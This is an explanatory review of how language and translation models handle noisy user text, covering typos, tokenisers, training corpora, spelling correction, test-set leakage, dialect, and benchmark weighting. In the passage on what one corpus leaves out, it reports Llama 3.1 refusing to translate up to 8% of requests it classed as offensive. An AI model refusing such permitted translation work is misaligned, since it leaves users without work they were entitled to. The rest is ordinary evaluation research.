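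Larger models usually lose less than smaller ones from the same family, as the tests with typos in French and English questions showed for Qwen 3. But size does not explain the differences between families. Peters and Martins compared two multilingual translation models of similar size, NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters and M2M with 1.2 billion. As they swapped letters in more English words, NLLB's performance declined about as slowly as that of the 3.3-billion-parameter version, while M2M's declined almost as fast as that of the far smaller OPUS. An NLLB model with 600 million parameters, half the size of M2M, also did better than M2M.

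The comparison also shows that training on many languages does not by itself make a model robust. Peters and Martins do not identify the cause. The two models were trained on different text, but they also differ in other ways.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokeniser. The models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters both lost 26% of their accuracy on average, and the one with 7 billion lost 22%. The researchers conclude that the tokeniser matters more than size. But they found that size made more difference for noise, their category for typos and similar damage, so their conclusion is weakest for misspelled text.

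Tao and colleagues tested 18 language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how much noise changed each model's next-token predictions. The level at which the effect of character noise flattened out did not correlate significantly with model size (correlation of 0.24). The models came from nine families, so differences in training may have hidden an effect of size.

### Training text: an experiment in Basque

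To test the effect of training text, researchers have to train models themselves. Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025), in *BERnaT*, did this for Basque with three collections:

- a standard corpus of 1.22 billion words, mostly from news, Wikipedia and filtered web pages
- a diverse corpus with 188 million words from social media and 21 million from books written between the 16th century and 1975, mostly before Basque had a standard form
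- both corpora combined

They trained models of three sizes on each collection, then trained every model further on labelled examples of each task. The six diverse tasks use social media posts, dialects and historical texts, and the nine standard tasks use mainly news and Wikipedia. The table shows average scores.

| Tasks | Parameters | Standard corpus | Diverse corpus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
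| Diverse | 51 million | 70.30 | 69.91 | 70.59 |
| Diverse | 124 million | 71.26 | 71.43 | 71.28 |
| Diverse | 355 million | 73.13 | 71.87 | 73.77 |
| Standard | 51 million | 74.10 | 71.66 | 73.56 |
| Standard | 124 million | 75.33 | 72.44 | 75.42 |
| Standard | 355 million | 76.83 | 74.48 | 77.88 |

Azurmendi and colleagues conclude that adding diverse text to the training data helps on both diverse and standard tasks. The largest models gained only 0.64 points on diverse tasks and 1.05 on standard ones. At the two smaller sizes, models trained on the combined corpus scored at most 0.3 points higher than those trained on the standard corpus, and the smallest model lost half a point on standard tasks.

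The gain on standard tasks comes entirely from one task, finding which expressions refer to the same person or thing. The large model scored 69.73 on it when trained on both corpora, compared with 58.04 when trained on standard text. On the other eight tasks, training on both corpora gave a slightly lower average, 78.90 compared with 79.18. The gain on the one task may be unreliable, because the standard-text models' scores on it fell from 64.45 to 58.04 as the models got larger.

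Results on the diverse tasks are more consistent. The large combined model beat the standard one on all four social media tasks, by 1.15 points on average, and was slightly better at labelling parts of speech in historical texts. It did worse on the dialect task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 72.82 to the standard model's 74.05 and was behind in all three dialects tested. Azurmendi and colleagues suggest that the task's 392,000 training examples, which are machine translations into standard Basque, outweighed what the model had learned earlier.

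The large model trained only on the diverse corpus averaged 73.57 on the four social media tasks, compared with 73.37 for the combined model and 72.22 for the standard model. Its training text had about a sixth as many distinct words as the standard model's, so for reading social media, a small amount of diverse text was more useful than a large amount of edited text. The small corpus was not a general substitute, however, because the same model did badly on sentence inference even in standard Basque.

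The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of training text, because each collection also had its own tokeniser. The tokeniser built from standard text split the diverse corpus into 1.62 pieces per word, compared with 1.42 for the one built from diverse text. Some of the advantage on social media may come from better tokenisation.

### Training on noise or correcting the input

A developer who expects noisy input can add errors to the training text or put a spelling or grammar corrector in front of the model. In 2021, Náplava and colleagues compared the two on several tasks. Both helped when the test text had as many errors as real writing. Correction worked better for grammatical analysis and for finding names, while training on noise worked better for translation, including on the real user sentences in FAUST.

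The difference probably depends on the amount of training data. There is little labelled data for grammar and names, and a model that goes through a small data set only a few times has little chance to learn both the task and how to handle errors. A separate corrector can learn from other text. Translation systems have millions of example sentences and enough capacity to learn both, and without a corrector they avoid its mistakes.

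Each remedy lowers performance on clean text, though only marginally in translation. The adapted systems overtook models trained only on clean text at fairly low noise levels, with at most about 5% of words affected. For grammatical analysis in Czech, training worked best when the training text had about as many errors as the test text, so a developer should estimate the error rate of real input before choosing how much noise to add.

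Noise training also works for language models. Tao and colleagues measured how far damaging 10% of the characters shifted a model's predictions, on a scale from 0 for no change to about 0.69 for completely different predictions. Additional training on noisy text lowered the average shift from 0.30 to 0.17. It also made a Qwen model more accurate at judging whether film reviews were positive, by 5% at the 10% noise level and 19% at the 30% level, without lowering its score on clean text. If the 30% noise affected characters, more than four in five five-letter words would contain an error, so the larger gain is weak evidence of how the model would handle ordinary messages.

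The gains may also be limited to the kind of noise used in training. In the sentence-similarity models, training on damaged characters helped only with damaged characters, but training on a mixture of noise types helped more broadly. Training on random typos is therefore unlikely to teach a model what "finna" means.

Spelling correction helped weak translation models most because misspellings had reduced their translation quality the most. Peters and Martins tested JamSpell, a fast spelling checker that looks at three words at a time, and a much larger corrector based on the language model mT5. When at least half of the English words contained errors, the larger corrector raised OPUS's COMET score by more than 40 points. It helped NLLB and Tower less and slightly hurt GPT-3.5, which already understood most of the misspellings and so had little to gain to offset the corrector's mistakes.

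On the Reddit comments in MTNT, both correctors hurt every system:

| System | Raw comments | With JamSpell | With mT5 corrector | Best of the three | Extra training on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 77.5 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| NLLB | 79.2 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 80.1 | 80.9 |
| Tower | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 81.6 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 80.2 | 82.2 | not tested |

The mT5 corrector lowered scores by at most 0.11 points on clean text, but by 1.1 to 1.3 points on Reddit comments. Clean text has even fewer errors than the comments, so the low number of misspellings can't fully explain the drop on Reddit. Peters and Martins note that both correctors were trained on other kinds of text. They may have treated names, slang and abbreviations as errors.

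The "best of the three" column uses the highest-scoring translation of each comment, which a program can identify only by comparing the translations with a reference. It shows that correction helped with some comments. But for OPUS and NLLB, extra training on translated Reddit comments helped more than even a perfect choice of when to correct would have. That training also teaches a system Reddit's vocabulary and tone, which a spelling corrector cannot supply.

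Tao and colleagues recommend spelling correction mainly for search systems that compare sentence representations, because character noise affects those systems more than it affects language models. They infer this from their measurements of noise. As with restoring accents, the result depends on whether the corrector repairs more words than it damages.

### Is forum text still out-of-domain?

A web crawl used to train a language model may include millions of forum posts or very few, depending on what the developer removed and added.

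Quality filters meant to remove gibberish, code and text in the wrong language can also remove informal writing, as the Romanian filter that required accented letters did. Azurmendi and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the share of nonstandard sentences in each of their Basque sources. The share was 0.1% in Wikipedia, between 1.8% and 3.0% in three general web collections, and 14% in social media. They think the two lowest web figures reflect heavier cleaning, though the collections may also have started from different pages.

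Filtering also complicates the TokSuite results. The models' English training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of high-quality web pages, so they had probably seen little informal writing. Models trained on less filtered text might be less affected by the same errors.

If a developer has published the filter used on its training data, a tester can run the raw test posts and their corrected versions through it. If 80% of the corrected posts pass but only 30% of the raw ones do, the filter must be rejecting posts because of their noise, since the topic is the same in both versions. Noisy posts on that topic will then be rare in the training data.

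Without the filter, the tokeniser offers a weaker clue. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokeniser built from web text with many examples of "teh" is more likely to have a single piece for it than one built from edited text. A tester can look up common misspellings in the tokeniser's vocabulary. The vocabulary reflects the text used to build the tokeniser, which may not be the text the model learned from, since developers often reuse existing tokenisers. Meta's OPT models, for instance, use GPT-2's.

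Training on text written by other models can make typos unfamiliar again. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos. They examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal state as a combination of learned features. In stories with a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active than in clean stories. Typos therefore changed the model's internal processing even though it read single characters, with no tokeniser to split misspelled words differently. The experiment had no comparison model trained on text with typos, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the clean training text.

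Developers usually train large models on a mixture of human and synthetic text, and seldom publish the proportions. A tester who can see a model's probabilities can compare a common misspelling, such as "becuase", with a random one, such as "becquse", in the same sentences. A model trained on a lot of unedited writing should assign the common one a much higher probability. If the probabilities are about equal over many words, the training text probably contained few human misspellings. The tester should choose pairs in which the tokeniser splits both misspellings into the same number of pieces, so that this number does not determine the result.

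### Test sets in the training data

A public test set can end up in a model's training data, and old forum posts are especially exposed because the original pages are also online. Training on the posts alone makes their spelling familiar to the model, and training on the data set's files can also give it the answers. MTNT has been public with its professional translations since 2018, and MultiLexNorm with its corrections since 2021.

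If the training text is available, the tester can search it for the test posts. This is easier with noisy spelling than with edited text. A short phrase such as "I would prefer them" could occur anywhere, but "politics used to be moooorrreeee pollliitte" almost certainly comes from one post. Even the short matches that Paloma's filter ignores can therefore be good evidence that a post was in the training text.

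For a closed model, the tester can supply the first half of a post and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces unusual misspellings exactly, the post was almost certainly in its training data. Not reproducing them is only weak evidence that the post was absent, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it word for word.

The order of the examples provides a statistical check when the model's probabilities are available. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order to any other. The tester calculates the probability of the whole file in that order and in K random orders, and counts the number b of random orders that score at least as high. The chance of so extreme a result without leakage is at most

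p = (b + 1) / (K + 1)

If none of 99 random orders scores as high as the published one, p is 0.01. The test is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. Sentences from the same post have to stay together during shuffling, and a file sorted by date or topic would give a false positive. The test can also miss a model that was trained on the Reddit posts but not on the file.

The most practical check is to collect new posts written after the model's training ended, have someone correct them, and repeat the paired test. If a model loses 2 points from noise on the old posts and 6 on the new ones, leakage may have hidden some of the loss on the old posts. The new posts could also be noisier, so the tester should run both sets through an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If that model loses about the same on both sets, leakage probably explains the newer model's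 difference.

Leakage can distort a paired test even when the answers stay secret. The raw posts were on the public web, while the corrected versions exist only in the data set. A model that saw the raw posts in training may handle them unusually well, which makes the gap between raw and corrected text smaller than it would be for new posts.

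## How far one noisy corpus represents real use

Two noisy test sets can show very different gaps between the same two systems. *Translating User Generated Content*, a 2018 poster by Rosales, Seddah and Wisniewski, compared two ways of translating French into English. Phrase-based translation, the older method, looks up short word sequences in a table learned from existing translations and combines the results. Neural translation uses a network that reads the sentence and generates the translation piece by piece. On news, the neural system scored 28.93 BLEU and the phrase-based system 24.55. The neural system did slightly worse than the phrase-based one on the Reddit comments in MTNT (23.27 to 24.03) and much worse on CrapBank, a new collection of French posts (13.43 to 23.68).

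In *A Comparison between NMT and PBSMT Performance for Translating Noisy User-Generated Content* (2019), Rosales Núñez, Seddah and Wisniewski trained one phrase-based and two neural translation systems on the same parliamentary debates and news commentary.

| Test text | Phrase-based, 2018 | Neural, 2018 | Phrase-based, 2019 | Older neural design, 2019 | Transformer, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
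| News | 24.6 | 28.9 | 22.5 | 29.1 | 27.4 |
| MTNT | 24.0 | 23.3 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 21.2 |
| CrapBank | 23.7 | 13.4 | 20.5 | 17.1 | 15.4 |

The phrase-based system still wins on CrapBank, but its lead over the older neural design is 3.4 points instead of 10.3. On MTNT it no longer beats either neural system.

Part of the difference comes from unknown words. The 2018 neural scores for news and MTNT match those Michel and Neubig had published for their own system, which didn't copy unknown words into the translation. All the 2019 systems copied them. The phrase-based scores also fell by 2 to 3 points, so the set-up must have changed in other ways too.

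The neural systems did badly on CrapBank mainly because they left out words or repeated them. One post says "Bon je veux regardé teen wolf moi mais ce soir", meaning the writer wants to watch the television series *Teen Wolf* tonight. The older neural system confused part of "teen" with the French word "te" (you), produced "I want to look at you" and stopped, since that is already a common English sentence. The Transformer translated a post begging people not to "spooooooooilez" the series as just "no", repeated many times. The phrase-based system produced "don't spooooooozt Teen Wolf", which is odd but keeps the message.

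The result also depended on the training text and the tokeniser. After training on a large collection of film subtitles, the phrase-based system scored 30.0 on CrapBank and the Transformer 26.9. When the researchers doubled the tokeniser's vocabulary to 32,000 pieces, the phrase-based score fell to 22.7 and the Transformer's rose to 27.8.

The gap between the best phrase-based system and the best Transformer differed widely even between two halves of CrapBank. The researchers had set aside 777 of its 1,554 posts for a final check. The phrase-based system won by 2.2 points on the first half (30.0 to 27.8) and by 11.4 on the half set aside (30.5 to 19.1). The researchers took this as confirmation that phrase-based translation was more robust. Both halves do favour the phrase-based system, but the gap was about five times as large on the second, so CrapBank gives a poor estimate of the gap on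 French social media as a whole.

The ranking of translation models newer than phrase-based systems can also depend on the corpus. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) tested three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of social media text. Tower had the best COMET score on every set except RoCS-MT, where Gemma 2 was ahead.

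### What one corpus leaves out

A single corpus fixes many things that vary in real use, including where the posts come from and when they were written. CrapBank comes from Facebook, Twitter, a video game forum and a health forum, while MTNT comes from Reddit. About 21% of the words in CrapBank's test half were missing from the systems' training text, compared with 10% in MTNT and 4% in news. Several of CrapBank's published examples are about *Teen Wolf*, so a system whose training text happens to include the name has an advantage that it would not have on posts from another year.

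The mistakes people can make depend on the language. Many French words sound alike but are spelled differently, and one CrapBank writer typed "trait fort" for "très fort" (very much). Rosales and colleagues show a translation in which "we love her very much" became "we love treating her strongly". A corpus of English typing slips would not test for such errors. Keyboards also differ, as the experiments with Korean typing errors showed. A forum's most active members write more of its posts than everybody else, so a corpus may mostly reflect how a small group writes.

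A translation corpus also reflects one view of what a good translation is. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the instructions to translators for their four data sets. Of the twelve kinds of non-standard writing they list, RoCS-MT and PFSMB (a later name for CrapBank) treat only five the same way. RoCS-MT's translators translated "gooooaaaal" with the normally spelled word, while those for the other three sets lengthened the translated word too.

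Rules for handling elements such as usernames can affect the score more than the quality of the translation does. On MMTC, a set of French tweets, the older translation model NLLB outscored language models by up to about 10 COMET points. Many of the tweets begin with a list of usernames, which Gemma and Llama left out. When the researchers told Gemma how to treat such elements, its score rose by about 9 points and matched NLLB's.

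A test can also miss a failure if the corpus leaves out the posts that cause it. Llama 3.1 refused to translate some text that it classed as offensive. When the prompt included the data sets' instructions, one of which was to preserve swearing, it refused up to 8% of requests on MMTC and PFSMB but at most 4% on RoCS-MT, whose creators had removed explicit content. A developer who tested only on RoCS-MT would underestimate how often users get no translation.

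### Random samples and hard cases

To estimate how well a system does on average, a tester needs to know how likely each message was to enter the test set. The simplest way is to draw messages at random. A light filter is also acceptable if the tester records the share q of messages that pass it and tests a random sample of the rest. The average loss from noise is then

L = q × L(passed) + (1 − q) × L(rejected)

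Suppose a filter keeps only posts with at least one unknown word, which make up 20% of all posts. If a system loses 5 points on those posts and 0.5 on the others, its average loss is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 points. Reporting 5 points as the typical loss would overstate the average more than threefold.

MTNT selected comments by rules, so its score could in principle help estimate a system's score on all the comments the rules were applied to. The estimate would also need the pass rate, which is the share of comments that met the rules, and a translated sample of the rejected comments. RoCS-MT picked its posts by hand, so it has no pass rate and can't be used this way. Adding more posts picked in the same way would make its score more precise but no more representative.

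Hand-picking messages is better than random sampling for finding failures. If one message in 50 contains a form that two models treat differently, a random sample of 500 messages contains about ten with that form. A researcher who searches for the form can collect 500 messages that contain it. The resulting test shows which model handles the form better, but not how often users will notice the difference.

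Uneven sampling does no harm if the researcher knows the sampling rates. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot in 2024. They sampled about 250 users for each number of active days, from 1 to 50 or more. This gave them far more heavy users than a random sample would have, which helped them compare the groups. To describe use as a whole, they drew a separate random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day.

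### Dialect and error

Many corpora of noisy text group typing errors with dialect, although dialect forms such as "finna" are not mistakes. According to Sperduti and Moreo, sociolinguists avoid the word "misspelling" for this reason and speak of "spelling variation" instead.

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, found that language identification software and parsers did worse on tweets resembling African-American English than on tweets associated with white speakers. If researchers use language identification software to select English tweets for a corpus, they lose a larger share of the tweets in this dialect, and the corpus then makes systems look fairer than they are.

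Normalising the text before testing hides how much worse a system works for people who write in a dialect. Suppose that 90% of users write standard English and 10% write a dialect, and that a system answers 90% of the first group's messages correctly but only 70% of the second group's. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If an editor rewrites all the dialect messages in standard English, the system answers 90% of both groups' messages correctly. Readers who compare the two overall scores would see that "noise" lowers accuracy by 2 points, and might dismiss this as a small effect of careless typing. The whole drop comes from the dialect messages, on which accuracy is 20 points lower than on the rewritten versions.

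An overall score can rise even when a change makes this inequality worse. If an update raises accuracy by 1 point for the larger group and lowers it by 5 points for the smaller one, the average still rises by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that language models associate African American English with stereotypes. A model could therefore understand every word and still treat the writer differently. A test on normalised text can't detect this, because editing has removed the features that the model reacts to.

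Good results on social media don't guarantee good results on dialect. In the Basque experiment, more varied training text made the largest model better at the social media tasks but worse at the dialect task. Automatic scorers can also bias the results. Nishimwe and colleagues cite a finding that CometKiwi handles dialect spelling poorly and gives standard output higher scores.

A tester can separate the effect of dialect from the effect of typing errors by preparing four versions of each message: standard and dialect, each with and without typos. Comparing the two versions without typos shows the effect of dialect, and comparing the versions with and without typos shows the effect of errors in each variety. Speakers of the dialect should write or check the dialect versions, since an outsider may mistake a regular feature of its grammar for an error and correct it.

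### What people type to chatbots

Social media posts may not represent chatbot messages well, because people usually write posts for other people to read and chatbot messages as requests for software to answer. The largest public source of chatbot messages is WildChat, a collection of millions of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. No one seems to have published a count of the spelling errors in these conversations.

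Such a count would not describe the average user anyway. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with their Bing Copilot data and found that it was heavily skewed towards proficient users. Over their study period, requests to write text rose from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations, but only from 6% to 12% on Bing, where looking up simple facts remained the main use. From late 2024, WildChat also contains many prompts that follow identical templates and appear to be generated by programs.

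WildChat's users may be heavy users even though *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of them had only one conversation. WildChat identifies people by their internet address, so one person can appear as several users. "Proficient" also describes what people ask for and how, so someone who appears only once can be proficient. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) describes the skew as difficult or impossible to measure because companies keep most conversations private. The Bing comparison measured part of it, but required access to Microsoft's data.

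The closest available error count comes from *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers had written into their software. A spelling checker flagged 16,989 possible errors after the researchers removed capitalised words and words with underscores. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and judged 33 to 40% to be real errors, which implies a typo in about one prompt in eight. Programmers reuse these prompts and have a reason to correct them, so questions that people type only once may contain more errors.

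Indirect evidence suggests that people write less carefully to chatbots than to human agents. *Mind the Gap* (2025) rated messages to human agents 5.3% higher for grammar and 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to chatbots. It doesn't compare these messages with social media posts, so it can't show whether forum text is too noisy or too clean to represent chatbot messages.

Real requests also differ from posts in length and form. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes 1,000 queries typed into a Danish system that retrieves documents and answers questions from them. Half had five words or fewer, 40.4% were lists of keywords and only 21.0% were well-formed sentences. A keyword query may contain no errors, but if a word is misspelled or missing an accent, the model has little context for interpreting it.

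Missing information can do more harm than informal writing. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) examined 718 requests developers had sent to coding agents, which are models that edit software on their own. They classified 87% of the requests as casual, compared with 6% of the problems in two standard benchmarks. They then had GPT-5.4 rewrite 381 benchmark problems in a casual style and tested versions with and without details such as how the program should behave.

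Seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer problems on average when the requests were both casual and short on detail. For the four models tested in more detail, casual style alone made no significant difference, changing the average by 0.0 points for bug fixes and −1.8 for new features. Leaving the desired behaviour out of the request lowered the score for bug fixes by 8 points. Casual requests written by GPT-5.4 aren't the same as requests with real typos, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of misspelling. But they show that a developer could make a model robust to every misspelling in a forum corpus without addressing the main difficulty of real requests, which is missing detail.

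The ranking also changed, though the evidence for this is weaker. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between these two models shifted by 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 7.3). But in their published scores, Qwen led by 50.1% to 49.1% on the original problems and MiMo led by 44.0% to 43.5% on the realistic ones, a shift of only 1.5 points. Unless a different calculation explains the larger figure, the two models are best treated as tied on both tests.

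### Patient messages

Medical questions show why an average score on forum text may not be enough. Gourabathina and colleagues reworded patients' messages without changing the medical facts, and checked whether four models gave the same advice. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 Reddit posts asking for medical advice.

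The researchers asked the models whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed other resources such as a test. They sampled each answer three times. Models sometimes change their answer even when the message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted that background rate. The table shows the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points.

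| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as lower case did, but most of the extra changes seem to have been towards more care. Lower case mostly shifted the advice towards staying at home, which is the more dangerous mistake. Colourful, dramatic wording had the largest effect. Overall accuracy didn't change in this part of the study, so reporting only accuracy would not have shown the shift towards less care.

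In a second experiment, programs played the patient in 1,333 cases and the models had to find the diagnosis. Typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format of the conversation. Every other change, including swapping the patient's gender and adding exclamation marks, lowered it by between 5 and 9 points. Such different changes are unlikely to do nearly equal harm, so something else that differed between the original and altered runs may have contributed.

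The study also does not test how patients really write, because a program inserted the typos and the smaller Llama model produced the uncertain and colourful versions. The same Llama model classified the advice in the first experiment, so its mistakes may have affected those results. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan to use changes written by people. All four models are old by 2026 standards.

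It is also unclear how much the advice should change, since a clinician might reasonably react to a patient who sounds frightened. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore tested both clinicians and language models on altered cases. The models changed their treatment advice more than the clinicians did in response to changes in gender and style, which supports the view that the models overreact to wording.

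People without a lawyer may also describe their case in hurried or non-standard writing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) added typos to legal questions at varying rates and found that performance fell more for some models than for others. The difference may be large enough to change their ranking, but the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

### The case for a single benchmark

There are good reasons to keep using one noisy corpus. Translating and annotating posts is expensive, so most developers can't build a new test set for every type of user. Because MTNT has not changed since 2018, researchers can compare new models with older ones on the same comments. Any noisy corpus also reveals failures that news does not. A developer who looked only at news scores in 2019 would have had no warning that neural translation could drop half of a French post.

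Systems often rank similarly on different noisy test sets. The four translation systems that Peters and Martins tested came out in nearly the same order on artificial typos and on real tweets. If a developer only needs to avoid a clearly fragile system, one corpus may be enough.

One corpus is much less reliable when the systems' scores are close or when the developer needs to know how often a system will fail. The CrapBank lead of 2.2 or 11.4 points shows how poorly one corpus can estimate failure rates. Comparing results over time also becomes less useful once models may have trained on the test posts.

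Settings chosen on one kind of text may fail on another even when accuracy hardly changes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested systems that turn a user's message into a decision and act only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on clean messages so that 95% of the decisions would be correct. That rate held for every system on new clean messages but failed on noisy ones. For one system, Jev 1.13, typos and mixed noise lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points, and missing accents had no detectable effect.

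The old benchmark is therefore worth keeping to flag possible problems and to allow comparison with earlier results. The choice between two similar models should depend on how they perform on a sample, even a small one, of the messages the system will actually receive.

### Weighting by actual use

If a system receives several types of text, its expected accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each type, weighted by that type's share of use. With w for the share and s for the accuracy,

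S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

In this invented example, a company compares models A and B on 200 messages of each of three types. Most of its users type short messages to a chatbot.

| Text | Share of use | A correct | B correct | Only A correct | Only B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | 10% | 168 (84%) | 156 (78%) | 22 | 10 |
| Chatbot messages | 70% | 160 (80%) | 170 (85%) | 12 | 22 |
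| Edited documents | 20% | 184 (92%) | 180 (90%) | 10 | 6 |

A beats B by 6 points on forum posts alone, and by 1 point if the company gives the three types equal weight. If the company weights them by actual use, A scores 0.1 × 84 + 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 92 = 82.8% and B scores 0.1 × 78 + 0.7 × 85 + 0.2 × 90 = 85.3%, so B is ahead by 2.5 points.

A *confidence interval* shows how much such a difference could be due to the luck of the sample. Both models answered the same messages, so only the messages on which one was right and the other wrong affect the difference. If b is the number that only B got right, c the number that only A got right and n the total, the difference d and its standard error SE are

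d = (b − c) / n

SE = √( ((b + c)/n − d²) / n )

The 95% interval is approximately d ± 1.96 × SE. For forum posts, B's difference from A is −6 points, with an interval from −11.5 to −0.5. For chatbot messages, the difference is +5 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +10.7. A scores significantly higher than B on the forum test, but choosing A would be wrong if the weighted scores are right. The forum interval accounts for sampling error in the 200 forum posts, but not for the fact that 90% of the company's text isn't forum posts.

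The standard error of the weighted difference combines those of the three types:

SE = √( w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + w₃²SE₃² )

This gives an interval from −1.6 to +6.6 points around B's lead of 2.5, so the company can't yet be confident that B is better. Almost all the uncertainty comes from chatbot messages because they have the largest weight. If the company tested 1,000 of them instead of 200 and the proportions stayed the same, the interval would run from +0.5 to +4.5 points. Testing 1,000 forum posts would hardly change the interval.

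These intervals assume that the messages are independent, which is too optimistic if several come from the same person. With m messages per person and a correlation r between their results, the useful sample size is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 40 people wrote five messages each and the correlation between messages from the same person (r) is 0.2, the 200 messages give as much information as about 111 independent ones. Taking one message from each of 200 people is better.

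The weights can be wrong too. With edited documents fixed at 20%, A would be ahead if forum posts made up more than about a third of the text. Any share well below a third leads to the same choice, so the company doesn't need an exact figure.

Public statistics are of limited help in setting the weights. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that about one message in ten involved tutoring in mid-2025, but such categories don't show how people typed. A developer usually has to take the weights from the product's own logs and decide whether to count messages or people. If 90 people send one message a week and 10 people send 30 each, the ten heavy users write 77% of the messages. Counting messages would then give a good estimate of the system's total errors but a poor one of the typical person's experience.

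The mix of uses can also change quickly. On Bing Copilot, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2% in six months, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones.
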